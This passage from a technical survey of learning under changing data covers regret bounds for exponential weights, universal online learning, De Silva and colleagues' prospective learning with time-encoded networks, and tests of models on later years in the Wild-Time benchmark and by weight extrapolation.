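Something similar holds for all stationary ergodic processes. A forecaster can take a method that solves the backward problem and apply it again each day to the record so far. Because the process is stationary, a large error on day n is as likely as in the backward problem with n days of archives, and that probability falls to zero. But small probabilities on infinitely many days can add up. If an event has a 1 in n chance of happening on day n, independently of the other days, it will almost certainly keep happening forever, at longer and longer intervals. So a forecaster who succeeds on almost every day may still never stop making large errors. Bailey showed that the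 average error over time goes to zero, a result that *Universal Coding and Prediction on Ergodic Martin-Löf Random Points* (2020) describes as giving a forecaster almost everything that is possible.

Morvai and Weiss present a single method that has this property and also works at every step for a large class of processes. In these processes, the distant past matters less and less, so two histories with the same long recent stretch give nearly the same chances for the next symbol. The method takes the longest recent pattern that has already occurred about √n times, up to a maximum length, and averages what came next after those occurrences.

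For a sequence of 0s and 1s, the maximum length is a tenth of the base-2 logarithm of n, rounded down, but at least one. Even with a million observations, the method uses only the latest symbol, and it would need about 10³⁰ observations to use the last ten. In practice, forecasters look further back and give up the guarantee.

Another approach is to forecast only on selected days. Morvai devised a scheme that waits until the whole record so far has repeated itself before making the next forecast. It converges for every stationary ergodic process of 0s and 1s, but unless the process is almost perfectly predictable, the waits grow like a tower of exponents that gains one exponent with each forecast.

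Bailey's theorem rules out a universal method whose errors eventually become small and stay small. But each process in the proof is built to defeat one particular method, and nothing suggests that weather records or written language resemble these processes, so the theorem is a weak reason for pessimism about practical systems. The positive results offer little reassurance either, because they apply as the record grows without limit and nobody can use them to work out whether 10,000 observations are enough.

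### Predicting without learning a distribution

Conversely, a forecaster can make useful predictions without estimating any probabilities. Suppose N predictors each give a forecast every round, and the forecaster has to combine them. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) begins with an easy case where the answers are yes or no and one predictor is always right, but nobody knows which one. The forecaster follows the majority of the remaining predictors and drops every predictor that errs. Each time the forecaster is wrong, at least half of the remaining predictors are dropped, so with ten predictors it makes at most three mistakes.

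Usually no predictor is perfect, so the exponential-weights algorithm reduces a predictor's influence after a mistake rather than dropping it. Every predictor starts with a weight of 1, and the algorithm's forecast is the weighted average of the predictors' forecasts. After each outcome, the algorithm multiplies each predictor's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a small positive number that sets how fast the weights react.

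The measure of success is regret, which is the forecaster's total loss minus the total loss of whichever predictor turns out to have been best. Suppose that losses lie between 0 and 1 and that the loss is convex, which means that an averaged forecast never does worse than the average of the separate losses. Squared error is an example. Then after T rounds

regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8,

and the best choice of η, √(8 ln N / T), gives

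regret ≤ √((T/2) ln N).

The proof tracks the sum of all the weights, which starts at N. If the best predictor's total loss is L*, its weight ends at e^(−ηL*), so the sum cannot end below that. The forecaster does badly only when predictors with a lot of weight do, and their losses shrink the sum. If the forecaster's total loss is L, the sum ends no higher than N · e^(−ηL + η²T/8). Combining the two limits and taking logarithms gives the first bound.

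With 1,000 rounds and ten predictors, the best η is about 0.136, so a completely wrong forecast reduces a predictor's weight by about 13%. The total regret is at most √(500 × 2.303), which is about 34, or 0.034 a round. The limit on total regret grows slowly with the number of predictors, reaching 83 for a million. Over 100,000 rounds with ten predictors, the limit per round falls to 0.0034. A forecaster who doesn't know the number of rounds in advance can shrink η over time, which roughly doubles the limit, to 68 in the first example.

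None of this requires the outcomes to come from a stationary process, or from any probability distribution. *How to Use Expert Advice*, by Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, likewise makes no assumption about how a sequence of yes-or-no outcomes arises. It counts a forecaster's expected number of mistakes, because a forecaster who must answer yes or no can choose partly at random to protect against a sequence designed to cause mistakes. After 1,000 rounds, a forecaster using ten predictors has ten weights that summarise how well each has done, but no estimate of how the outcomes are distributed.

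The guarantee limits only how much worse the forecaster can do than the best predictor, so the forecaster can still do badly if all the predictors do. If the best of the ten has a total loss of 400 over 1,000 rounds, the forecaster's loss could be as high as 434. The guarantee also compares the forecaster with a single predictor over the whole period, which is a low standard when conditions change. Suppose one predictor always forecasts 0 and another always forecasts 1, and the outcomes are 500 zeros followed by 500 ones. Each predictor has a loss of 500, so the forecaster could lose up to 519 under the theorem, although switching from the first predictor to the second after round 500 would have produced no loss.

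The algorithm also must receive each outcome before the next round. This requirement is easier to meet for daily weather forecasts than for 30-year mortgages, whose defaults may take years to appear. When forecasts affect outcomes, as in performative prediction, low regret means only that the forecaster did nearly as well as the best predictor on the outcomes that occurred. Following that predictor from the start might have changed the outcomes.

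### When learning is possible at all

Exponential weights need no assumptions about the data because they guarantee only a small regret, not a small loss. Hanneke (2017), in *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, keeps small loss as the goal and looks for the weakest assumption that makes it achievable. Inputs come from an arbitrary stochastic process, and a fixed but unknown rule determines each label without noise. The learner succeeds if its average loss goes to zero whatever the rule is.

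The answer depends on what the learner sees. Hanneke considers a learner that trains on the first n labelled cases and then stops, one that then keeps seeing new inputs without labels, and an online learner that gets the right label after every prediction.

For the first two, learning is possible under exactly the same processes. The condition is that the process must not keep spending a substantial share of its time in new territory. More precisely, take any sequence of sets of inputs, each inside the one before, that shrinks until no input belongs to all of them. The expected long-run share of time that the process spends in these sets must shrink to zero as well. (Where the share never settles, Hanneke uses the highest level to which it keeps returning.)

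All stationary processes meet this condition, as do some processes whose input frequencies never converge. Hanneke describes one that alternates between two inputs, with each stretch three times as long as the last. It has no stable distribution to learn, but a learner that has seen the labels of both inputs will never make another mistake. A process whose inputs are 1, 2, 3 and so on fails the condition, because every input is new and the rule can give it any label.

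An online learner can cope with more processes than a model that stops training. Suppose the first input appears once, the second twice, the third four times, and so on, doubling each time. A model that stops training will soon face only inputs it has never seen. An online learner can memorise each input's label the first time the input appears. Over a million steps it meets only 20 different inputs, so it makes at most 20 mistakes.

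Hanneke left open exactly which processes allow online learning and whether one method could handle all of them. Blanchard (2022), in *Universal Online Learning*, answered both questions for bounded losses. Learning is possible exactly when, for every division of the possible inputs into countably many regions, the number of regions visited grows more slowly than the number of steps. One method works for all such processes. It copies the label of the nearest earlier input, but discards an input after copying its label twice. The ordinary nearest-neighbour method fails on some of these processes because it can keep copying the label of one misleading example indefinitely.

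These results place no limits on the rule. In *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes*, Hanneke and Wang (2025) ask what changes if the learner knows that the rule belongs to a particular class. One of their examples is the class of thresholds, such as the unknown pass mark of an exam. They prove that a learner who knows the process that generates the scores can always learn the pass mark well enough for its average error to approach zero, but that no single method does this for every process.

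A simplified case shows why. Suppose the learner has a list of the million scores that will come up. A pass mark can divide them in at most 1,000,001 ways. If the learner treats each way as a predictor and follows the majority of those that fit the results so far, it makes at most 19 mistakes. Without the list, each new score might fall between the highest known fail and the lowest known pass, where the earlier results are no help. For any method, there is a sequence of such scores on which it is wrong at least half the time. Exponential weights doesn't depend on knowing how inputs will arrive, but the limit on mistakes here does.

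Hanneke and Wang also show that the same processes allow learning when the labels are noisy or even chosen by an adversary, if success means low regret against the best rule in the class. *Universal Multiclass Transductive Online Learning* (2026) extends part of this theory to problems with more than two labels. It identifies the classes of rules that can be learned under any process, provided the learner knows that process.

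Hanneke's results cover very severe covariate shift but exclude concept drift. In the clinic example, they would cover a large influx of new patients but not the telephone reminders. In *Prospective Learning*, De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) let the best rule change over time and judge a learner by its expected loss over the whole future.

Hanneke also proves that, when there are infinitely many possible inputs, no statistical test can reliably determine from data whether a process meets the condition for learning, even as the number of observations grows without limit. A clinic with a million patient records still has to assume that most of its future patients will be of kinds it has already seen.

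## Data that change by a rule: the proposal called prospective learning

In prospective learning, a framework proposed by De Silva and colleagues, the right answer for the same input can change from one day to the next. The learner uses dated examples to look for a pattern in those changes.

The idea goes back to a 2022 paper in which De Silva and colleagues distinguished adapting to change from anticipating it. In one of their tests, two tasks with opposite labels alternated every 500 steps. A method that updated after every example made many errors just after each switch and then slowly recovered. A learner that anticipated the switches would have the right rule ready for each one.

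### One predictor for every future time

Ordinary learning produces a single rule, while a prospective learner uses the data from the first t steps to produce an infinite sequence of rules, h = (h₁, h₂, …), where h_s applies to the case that arrives at step s. In practice, the sequence can be one program that takes both the case and the step number as inputs.

The data come from a stochastic process Z, which at step s produces an input X_s and an outcome Y_s. The future loss of a sequence of rules is

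ℓ̄_t(h, Z) = lim sup_{τ→∞} (1/τ) · Σ_{s=t+1}^{t+τ} ℓ(s, h_s(X_s), Y_s).

Here h_s(X_s) is the prediction at step s, and ℓ is a loss between 0 and 1 that compares that prediction with the outcome. The sum divided by τ is the average loss over the τ steps after t, and τ then grows without limit. If the average never settles, "lim sup" is the highest level to which it keeps returning.

Many futures can follow the same past, so the prospective risk is the expected future loss given the record so far, z_≤t:

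R_t(h) = E[ℓ̄_t(h, Z) | z_≤t].

The prospective Bayes risk, R*_t, is the lowest prospective risk that any sequence of rules based on that record could have. Unlike the ordinary Bayes risk, it can depend on what has happened so far.

This standard is demanding because the learner has to commit at step t to a rule for every later step. In Cover's forward problem, the forecaster sees each outcome before estimating the next, and even then no method solves the problem for every stationary process.

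### An alternating coin and a chain that forgets

De Silva and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a coin whose bias alternates. The chance of a 1 is 0.2 at odd steps and 0.8 at even steps. Someone who always predicts 0 is wrong 20% of the time at odd steps and 80% at even steps, or 50% overall. Always predicting 1 is no better. More data doesn't help, because no single prediction suits both odd and even steps. A learner that takes the time step into account can predict 0 at odd steps and 1 at even steps. It is then wrong only 20% of the time, which is the prospective Bayes risk.

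The learner can find this rule by keeping separate counts for odd and even steps. If it is given the fact that the two biases mirror each other, it can flip every even outcome and pool the counts, which takes fewer tosses. If it isn't given the times when the bias changes, it has to detect the changes with a statistical test, which takes more tosses. In simulations, all three versions approached 20%.

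The coin is as predictable a million steps ahead as it is one step ahead. In another example, the current state becomes less useful for predicting later ones. A chain has two states, 0 and 1, and switches between them with probability 0.9 at each step. Someone who knows the current state can predict the next one with a 10% error rate, but the best possible error rate k steps ahead is (1 − 0.8^k)/2, which climbs towards 50%. Prospective risk averages over an endless future in which the first few steps carry no weight, so the prospective Bayes risk is 1/2.

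To make the near future count, De Silva and colleagues also consider a discounted loss,

(1 − γ) · Σ_{s=t+1}^{∞} γ^{s−t−1} · ℓ(h_s(X_s), Y_s),

where γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, the next step carries 10% of the total weight, and each later step carries 90% of the weight of the one before.

| Steps ahead | Best guess | Error rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Other state | 10% | 10% |
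| 2 | Same state | 18% | 9% |
| 3 | Other state | 24% | 8.1% |
| 10 | Same state | 45% | 3.9% |
| 20 | Same state | 49% | 1.4% |

Multiplying error by weight and adding up all the steps gives

1/2 − (0.1 × 0.8) / (2 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8)) = 0.357.

A learner that estimates the switching probability from past observations approaches this figure. A chain that stays in its current state with probability 0.9 has the same best risk, because its current state predicts the next one equally well.

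Predictions about the distant future can be better than coin flips. If a two-state chain stays where it is with probability 0.9 when in state 0 and 0.5 when in state 1, it spends five-sixths of its time in state 0, so always predicting 0 is wrong one time in six. But an ordinary learner that ignores time would find that rule too.

### What the theorems promise

Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the rule with the lowest average training loss. De Silva and colleagues ask when this works for changing data. They call a learner strong if, with arbitrarily high probability, its risk eventually comes arbitrarily close to the prospective Bayes risk. A weak learner only has to beat chance by some fixed amount.

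Their Proposition 1 says that empirical risk minimisation without time as an input can fail in two ways. On some processes it isn't even a weak learner. If every label flips at every step, any fixed rule is wrong half the time. On others it is weak but not strong. Suppose there are three equally common inputs, and only one of them has a label that flips. A fixed rule can be right about the other two but is wrong about that one half the time, so its error rate can't fall below 1/6, although a rule that uses the time would make no errors. (The published proof gives 1/3, because it adds the error rates at odd and even times instead of averaging them.)

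A formula in the paper's appendix covers a more realistic case. Suppose a laboratory uses an instrument to tell sick patients from healthy ones. The two groups' average readings differ by two standard deviations, but every other day the instrument reads two standard deviations too high. The best fixed cut-off misclassifies 26% of patients, and using a separate cut-off for each kind of day reduces this to 16%.

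According to Theorem 1, empirical risk minimisation over whole sequences of rules is a strong learner for any finite family of processes if two conditions hold. The learner's list of candidate sequences grows as data accumulate.

- The list must eventually contain sequences whose risk is close to the prospective Bayes risk.
- The average loss of each candidate on the record must become a good guide to its long-run future loss, for all the candidates on the current list at once.

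Under these conditions, the learner can pick the candidate that has done best so far. (More exactly, it looks at each candidate's average loss over the first m steps, for every m from some starting point up to t, and picks the candidate whose highest average is lowest.)

Theorem 2 shows that the second condition can always be met for a finite family of processes if the first condition holds and the candidates can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The learner has to wait long enough before it considers more candidates. The length of the wait depends on the processes in the family, and the theorem gives no figure for it.

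For data that repeat in a cycle, De Silva and colleagues find that the number of steps needed grows at most in proportion to the cycle's length, since each point in the cycle may need its own examples. For a yearly cycle, that could mean many years of records.

Nobody yet knows whether weak learning can always be turned into strong learning here, as it can in Valiant's model when the distribution is arbitrary.

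### Giving a network the time

To build such a learner, De Silva and colleagues add the time to a neural network's inputs. They encode the step number t as 50 numbers, the sines and cosines of πt/i for i from 1 to 25. Each sine-cosine pair repeats every 2i steps, so the periods are 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 50 steps. They then train the network as usual.

They tested this on three sets of data. In a synthetic task, the input was a positive or negative number and the label was its sign, but the labels swapped every 20 steps. The other two used MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories). In each, four tasks took turns, ten steps at a time, using different but overlapping groups of categories. The fourth category, for example, had label 4 in one task and label 1 in the next, so the network couldn't give the right label from the picture alone.

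None of the comparison methods accounted for time. Follow-the-Leader fits one rule to all past data. Online gradient descent adjusts a network at every step using the last eight examples. Bayesian gradient descent learns a series of tasks without information about when they change. After training on the first t steps, each learner predicted the rest of the sequence with no further updates.

The network with clocks did far better than the other methods. Its error fell towards zero on the synthetic task and approached the lowest possible level on both image collections. Random guessing has an error rate of 50% on the synthetic task and 74.2% on the images.

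The comparison disadvantaged the two gradient methods, which are designed to keep updating. Once frozen at step t, they can only apply whatever suited the latest task. The results show that a rule that takes time as an input beats one that doesn't when neither can learn anything more, which matters if outcomes take years to arrive. A method that sees each outcome promptly would be at less of a disadvantage, as in the 2022 test, where the errors came mainly after each switch.

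De Silva and colleagues also tried random changes. In one experiment, the task switched at random between two options for ten steps, then between two different options for the next ten, and so on. Knowing the time helped the network because each pair of tasks was used at set times. When a single random process with fixed probabilities chose the tasks throughout, Follow-the-Leader did as well as the network with clocks. This fits the theory, because in the long run knowing the time doesn't help predict which task such a process will choose.

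### The clock has to suit the change

The synthetic task and the image tasks all repeated every 40 steps, and one of the 25 clocks that the designers gave the network has a period of exactly 40 steps. The network still had to learn which clock mattered and what to do at each point in the cycle.

A follow-up paper, *Prospective Learning in Retrospect* (Bai, Shuai and colleagues, 2025), showed that the best way to represent time for a network depends on how the data change. It compared a network that received sines and cosines of time with one that received powers of time (t, t², t³ and so on) on two processes. The first process switched between two tasks every ten steps. In the second, the boundary between two classes moved steadily in one direction, so the task changed slightly at every step. The network with sines and cosines did best on the repeating process, while the one with powers did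 best on the steady trend and failed on the repeating process.

A developer therefore has to know, or guess, what kind of change to expect. Details of the original method also affected the results. De Silva and colleagues found that the frequencies commonly used in language models worked poorly on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, feeding in the clocks with the image instead of at a later stage raised the error by almost 20 percentage points.

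Other results from the follow-up are more encouraging. The original tests supplied one example per step. Bai and colleagues let the number vary at random, with none at some steps and several at others, and the network still learned the repeating process. It also learned when it could use each example only once, though it then needed nearly ten times the roughly 250 examples it needed otherwise. Gradient-boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees of yes-or-no questions, learned faster than the network when given the same clocks.

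### Learners that act

A spam filter changes the problem it solves, because spammers alter their messages to get past it. *Optimal Control of the Future via Prospective Learning with Control* (Bai, Acharyya and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to motivate extending prospective learning to learners whose decisions affect what happens next. The paper proves a theorem like Theorem 1 for this setting but leaves open how much data such a learner needs.

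In their test, a simulated animal forages on a track of seven cells. Food appears alternately at two patches three cells apart, and its value decays after it arrives. The simulation never restarts. To do well, the animal has to leave a patch while some food remains and reach the other when the food there is fresh.

The animal sees only the food in its own cell, so one model estimates what it would find in any cell at any time, and another estimates its total reward after that. It plans six steps ahead with up to three moves per step, so it compares at most 729 routes. It takes the first step of the best route and then plans again. After 200 steps of random wandering, it needed about 20 more to reach the best possible performance. Three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, which learn from rewards by trial and error, reached that level only when given the time as an input, and they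 took orders of magnitude longer.

The spam problem remains untested, however. The animal's moves determine what it eats, but the food arrives on the same timetable whatever it does, and the 200 steps of wandering covered at least ten full cycles of that timetable. An earlier example in the 2024 paper has a similar gap. It lets a chain's probability of staying in the same state depend on the learner's prediction, which would be performative prediction, but the simulation sets that probability to 0.1 for both possible predictions, so the predictions had no effect on the outcomes.

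### Language models and hidden patterns

In 2024, De Silva and colleagues also asked whether language models could do prospective learning. They showed Llama-7B and Gemma-7B up to 100 outcomes from a coin or chain, described the type of process in English, and asked for the next 20. The models' error didn't fall as they saw more outcomes, even for an ordinary biased coin. When asked to generate tosses with a 75% chance of a 1, the models gave 1 an average probability of about 50%. De Silva and colleagues said these experiments did not settle the question, and both models are now long out of date.

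Later tests gave much better results on a related task. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen and Llama models on sequences in which a hidden state changes at random and determines the probabilities of the visible symbols. A hospital's daily admissions might behave like this if an unseen epidemic came and went. The models were given only the symbols and predicted the next one. The tests covered 234 versions of the process, with 4,096 sequences for each and up to 2,048 symbols per sequence.

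The models' accuracy approached that of a predictor given the true probabilities, as long as the process wasn't too random and the hidden state didn't depend too heavily on the distant past. The models also did better than standard statistical methods fitted to the same sequences.

In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 12 models and 75 versions of the process. The models' predictions again approached the best possible as the sequences grew longer, with some exceptions. The researchers also compared the models with known algorithms, but none matched the models' behaviour throughout.

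This is strong evidence that language models can pick up a hidden regularity from a sequence without further training. It doesn't directly overturn the 2024 result, because the models in the newer tests had to predict only the next symbol, and they saw each true symbol before predicting the one after it. The 2026 study also considered only hidden chains whose transition matrices have real, positive eigenvalues, which excludes states that tend to switch back and forth, such as those behind the alternating coin. In both studies, the probabilities governing the hidden state and the symbols stayed fixed.

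### The rule of change has to last

That last assumption is just as important to prospective learning. Suppose we group the alternating coin's tosses into pairs, each with an odd toss and the even toss that follows. A pair is 0 then 1 with probability 64%, two 0s or two 1s with probability 16% each, and 1 then 0 with probability 4%. These probabilities are the same for every pair, and the pairs are independent. The data therefore satisfy the i.i.d. assumption if we treat each pair, rather than each toss, as a case.

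The same method works for the image tasks with blocks of 40 steps. For the moving boundary, the distance between each input and the boundary keeps the same distribution, even though the inputs and the boundary both move. In each case the learner succeeds because something stays constant and its candidate rules can express it.

Konrad Kording, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, accepts a version of this point in a blog post. A world whose rules change according to a fixed law can be rewritten as one with unchanging rules and more variables. Kording still thinks it helps to separate the fast timescale of events from the slow timescale on which the rules change. That seems reasonable, because developers then have to say what kind of change they expect.

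If the rule of change stops holding, a learner that relies on it can do worse than one that ignores time. Suppose that after 1,000 tosses the alternating coin's pattern shifts by one step, so that odd steps now have the bias that even steps used to have. The learner that had been wrong 20% of the time is now wrong 80% of the time, while one that always predicts 0 is still wrong half the time. If the first learner keeps adding new tosses to its old counts, it will take about another 1,000 before its predictions flip. A learner that used only recent tosses would recover sooner, but it would be adapting to the change after it happened rather than anticipating it.

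Theorem 1 doesn't protect against this. It guarantees good results only eventually, so it can hold for a family of processes that includes one whose rule changes at step one million. For that process, good results may not come until long after the change. Relying on a learner's record sooner requires assuming that the rule won't change in this way, and the record up to step one million would be the same whether or not it did.

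In 2022, De Silva and colleagues described past and future as "predictably related to some degree" and conjectured that some sequences of tasks are too complicated to learn from any finite amount of data. They did not propose a way to measure how complicated a sequence is, so developers can't yet use the conjecture to identify which sequences can't be learned.

Assuming that data change by a fixed rule, rather than not at all, can still help with regular changes, such as a shop's seasonal sales. Adding the date to a model doesn't help with a one-off event, such as the closure of the practice near the clinic.

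Every process in the prospective-learning experiments followed rules that the researchers had chosen. De Silva and colleagues say they did not use existing benchmarks for changing data because the changes in them aren't predictable, which would make prospective learning pointless. They say it "remains to be seen" in which real applications their approach will outperform ordinary learning. Bai and colleagues likewise leave complex real environments to future work. Methods that extrapolate trends have so far struggled on real text and images.

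## Text and image models tested on later years

Real photographs and text can test whether a model can learn from the past what later data will look like. They are a harder test than the prospective-learning experiments because nobody chooses how hairstyles, headlines or cities change.

### A benchmark of real changes

Much of this research uses *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark, or shared set of tests, with five dated datasets and six prediction tasks. Its main test is a backtest that scores a model on all the years after a cut-off date, without updating the model. For the yearbook portraits, the cut-off is 1970. The table compares a standard model's scores on held-out cases from the training years with its scores on later cases.

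| Task | Years covered | Training years | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, from US high-school yearbook portraits | 1930–2013 | 98.0 | 79.5 |
| Land use, from satellite images | 2002–2017 | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 2008–2019 | 73.0 | 61.3 |
| Death in hospital | 2008–2019 | 90.9 | 72.9 |
| Topic of a news story, from its headline | 2012–2018 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
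| Subject of a research paper, from its title | 2007–2022 | 53.8 | 45.9 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for predictions of deaths in hospital. For those, the score is the percentage chance that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing would score 50.

Every score fell, by between 4 and 18.5 points. Yao and colleagues trained models on examples from both periods and conclude that the scores fell because the data changed, not because some years were harder than others. But they accepted a dataset only if performance on it dropped substantially and gradually, so the benchmark can't show how common such decay is. The decay wasn't always steady. Models trained on portraits from before 1970 did better on portraits from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986.

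The benchmark paper then compared 13 training methods. Some train on one period after another while protecting what the model learned earlier. Others look for features that predict the outcome equally well in every past period and so may keep doing so in later ones. No method was consistently better than standard training, and five different methods came first across the six tasks. Elastic weight consolidation, which resists changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier data, came first on readmissions and paper titles but scored 11 points below standard training on deaths in hospital.

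### Predicting the next model

None of those 13 methods predicts how the data will change. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested one that does, along with some more cautious alternatives. They asked whether a model can work on future data when its builders have seen none of it and don't fully know the process that produces it, so they used no future data at any stage of building the models, including choosing the settings.

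They first saved a series of models, one for each month or year, each made by training the previous model further on only the new period's data. The saved models were θ₁, θ₂, …, θ_t, where each θ is the full list of a model's parameters, or weights. They aimed to use these lists to construct a new one, θ̃_{t+δ}, that would work well δ periods later.

The simplest choice is to keep using the latest model, θ_t. Another is to average the past models, in case the older ones still contain something useful. Shrinking multiplies every weight in the latest model by the same factor:

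θ̃_{t+δ} = α · θ_t, with α between 0 and 1.

A model's weights tend to grow as training continues. Madaan and colleagues reasoned that large weights show that a model relies heavily on current data, and that smaller weights might make it less overconfident about later data.

Extrapolation continues the recent trend in each weight:

θ̃_{t+δ} = θ_t + α · (θ_t − θ_{t−Δt}) / Δt.

Here Δt is the time between two saved models, and α sets how far to continue the trend. Suppose a weight was 0.50 last month and is 0.53 now. Extrapolation gives 0.56 with α = 1, and 0.515 with α = −0.5, which lies between the two past values. Shrinking the latest value by multiplying it by 0.957 would give 0.507.

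The researchers chose α without future data by simulating a forecast made one period earlier. They built candidate models using only what was available then, scored them on current data, and used the best-scoring value of α for the real forecast.

The news tests used articles from 2012 to 2016, divided by month. Two versions of the language model T5, with 70 million and 770 million parameters, learned to predict article text and summarise articles. The other tests used four of the Wild-Time datasets: headlines, paper titles, satellite images and yearbook portraits. All the models were far smaller than today's leading language models, so the study does not show whether much larger ones would behave the same way.

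### The latest model is hard to beat

Madaan and colleagues trained models on the Wild-Time datasets up to a cut-off year, which they moved forward step by step. They tested each model on the next three years of data for headlines, six for paper titles and satellite images, and ten for portraits. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Method | Portraits | Headlines | Paper titles | Satellite images |
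|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model | 92.6% | 70.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% |
| Latest model, shrunk | 92.6% | 70.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% |
| Average of past models | 87.3% | 68.8% | 41.1% | 28.6% |
| Extrapolated weights | 81.8% | 66.3% | 40.7% | 12.5% |
| Training on all past data | 92.1% | 69.4% | 42.8% | 32.8% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 92.8% | 70.1% | 43.2% | 18.0% |

No method consistently beat the latest model. Averaging past models scored 2 to 6 points lower, and extrapolation scored 4 to 20 points lower. Training on all past data did slightly better than the latest model on satellite images, and elastic weight consolidation did slightly better on portraits. Both leads were about the size of the variation between repeated runs, and both methods did clearly worse than the latest model on paper titles.

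Shrinking made no difference on these four datasets, as expected if the best factor was 1 or very close to it. It helped on the news tasks, where the factor was 0.957 for the smaller T5 model and 0.988 for the larger one. Performance there was measured by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each point, so lower is better. In a test on summaries over two future years, the latest version of the smaller model had an average perplexity of 7.58, compared with 7.56 for the shrunken version and 9.27 for the extrapolated version. In the second year, shrinking reduced perplexity from 7.66 to 7.59.

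That is an improvement of about 1%. Updating the model matters far more. A summarisation model trained once, in January 2012, later had a perplexity about 30% higher than one updated every month. The researchers also used a single shrinking factor for every month, which fits their ban on future data only if they chose it using the earliest months.

### Why the trend in the weights misleads

To find out why extrapolation did so badly, Madaan and colleagues made an exception to their own rule in one test and used later summaries to find the best α for each month. The best value was often below one and sometimes negative, meaning that a step back towards an older model worked best. It also fluctuated over time, so the best value for one month was a poor guide to the next. Extrapolation with α = 0 returns the latest model, so it could have matched that model everywhere if past data had reliably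 shown when to choose α = 0.

Part of the problem is that many different settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. Imagine a network that adds the outputs of two hidden units, which are identical except for their weights. In January the weights are 1 and 5. In February, after fresh training, they are 5 and 1. The two networks give identical predictions, because only the order of the units has changed. But extending the apparent trend to March gives weights of 9 and −3, which would generally produce different predictions even though nothing in the world had changed.

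In an experiment with artificial data, each coefficient in the true relation between inputs and outcomes followed a cubic curve over time. In a linear model, each coefficient has only one correct value, so the fitted coefficients followed the curves and extrapolating them worked well. A neural network fitted the same data equally well at each step, but extrapolating its weights gave much worse predictions.

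Training each model from the previous one reduces the problem, because successive sets of weights stay close together. When each month's model was instead trained separately from the same starting point, the weights followed a jagged path and all the methods did worse. Extrapolation still didn't work even when each model started from the previous one.

The other difficulty is the small number of points in time. A decade of yearly data gives ten saved models, each with millions of weights, and estimating a curved path through so many dimensions could take vastly more points. The researchers tried learning one typical change from the whole series instead of using only the last two models, and added a term that adjusted the size of the step to how far ahead they were predicting. This still did worse than the latest model. When they compressed the weights into two dimensions, the saved models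 lay roughly in date order, but nobody has yet found a way to use that order to make a better forecast.

Extrapolating a trend in weights can work when the task does not change. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) applied almost the same formula within a single run that trained a language model on problems with checkable answers. The researchers extrapolated linearly from the weights at steps 0 and 300 and tested the resulting models on contest mathematics. Performance rose for extrapolations up to about step 900, then declined as errors in the estimated slope grew. The extrapolation was over training steps, not calendar time, and the task stayed the same throughout.

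### Earlier gains that used later data

Results had looked more promising before the ban on future data. In *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023) trained copies of T5, each on text from a single month or year. They subtracted the original model's weights from each copy's and called the difference a time vector. Vectors from neighbouring years were more alike than vectors from distant years.

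They used these vectors to update a model that had learned to summarise news from 2012. For a target year such as 2016, the recipe was

2016 summariser ≈ α₁ · (2012 summariser) + α₂ · (2016 text) − α₃ · (2012 text),

where each term in brackets is a time vector. The last two terms are meant to capture how the language of the news had changed. The updated models beat the original on later years, and the advantage grew as the gap widened.

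This recipe needs text from 2016 but not summaries of it. That is reasonable, since raw text usually becomes available long before anyone has labelled it. The choice of α₁, α₂ and α₃ is harder to defend as a test of forecasting, because Nylund and colleagues tried every combination from a grid on each target year and reported the best. This requires correct answers from that year and is a form of temporal leakage. Changing α₁ alone, which adds no information about the new year, also improved the scores, so some of the benefit may have come from the tuning.

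Time vectors are better supported as a way to fill gaps between years. In a task of inferring political affiliation, an equal average of the 2015 and 2020 vectors scored 0.78 on the years between, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The 2015 model scored 0.69, the 2020 model scored 0.70, and a model trained on the right year scored 0.83. *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* (2026) likewise blends models from neighbouring periods to search documents from the times in between. Both methods use data from before and after the target period, but a forecaster has only the earlier data.

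A model trained on news from a given month tended to do relatively well on the same month in other years, a pattern that a forecaster could use. A straight line through the last two months can't represent a yearly cycle, so later text may still be partly predictable even though that method failed.

### How much of the past to use

Even if extrapolation is unreliable, a developer must still decide how much old data to keep. A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose a quantity's true mean rises by d at each step, and observations scatter around that mean with variance s². A forecaster estimates the current mean by averaging the last n observations.

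The random scatter contributes s²/n to the expected squared error, so a longer window helps. But the observations are on average about n/2 steps old, so the estimate lags behind the true mean by about dn/2. Squaring the lag and adding it to the first term gives

error ≈ s²/n + d²n²/4.

Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives −s²/n² + d²n/2 = 0, so the error is smallest at

n = (2s²/d²)^(1/3).

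With s = 1 and d = 0.01, the best window is about 27 observations. The drift per step is a hundredth of the typical scatter, so it would be invisible in a plot of those 27 points.

| Observations averaged | Error from scatter | Error from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.003 | 0.103 |
| 27 | 0.037 | 0.018 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.250 | 0.260 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 25.000 | 25.001 |

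With 1,000 observations, the scatter has almost vanished, but the estimate lags the current mean by about 5 units. Using only the latest observation would give an error 25 times smaller. If the mean had not drifted, the error with 1,000 observations would have been 0.001. The best window grows slowly as conditions become more stable. If the drift were ten times slower, the best window would be about 126 observations, less than five times as long.

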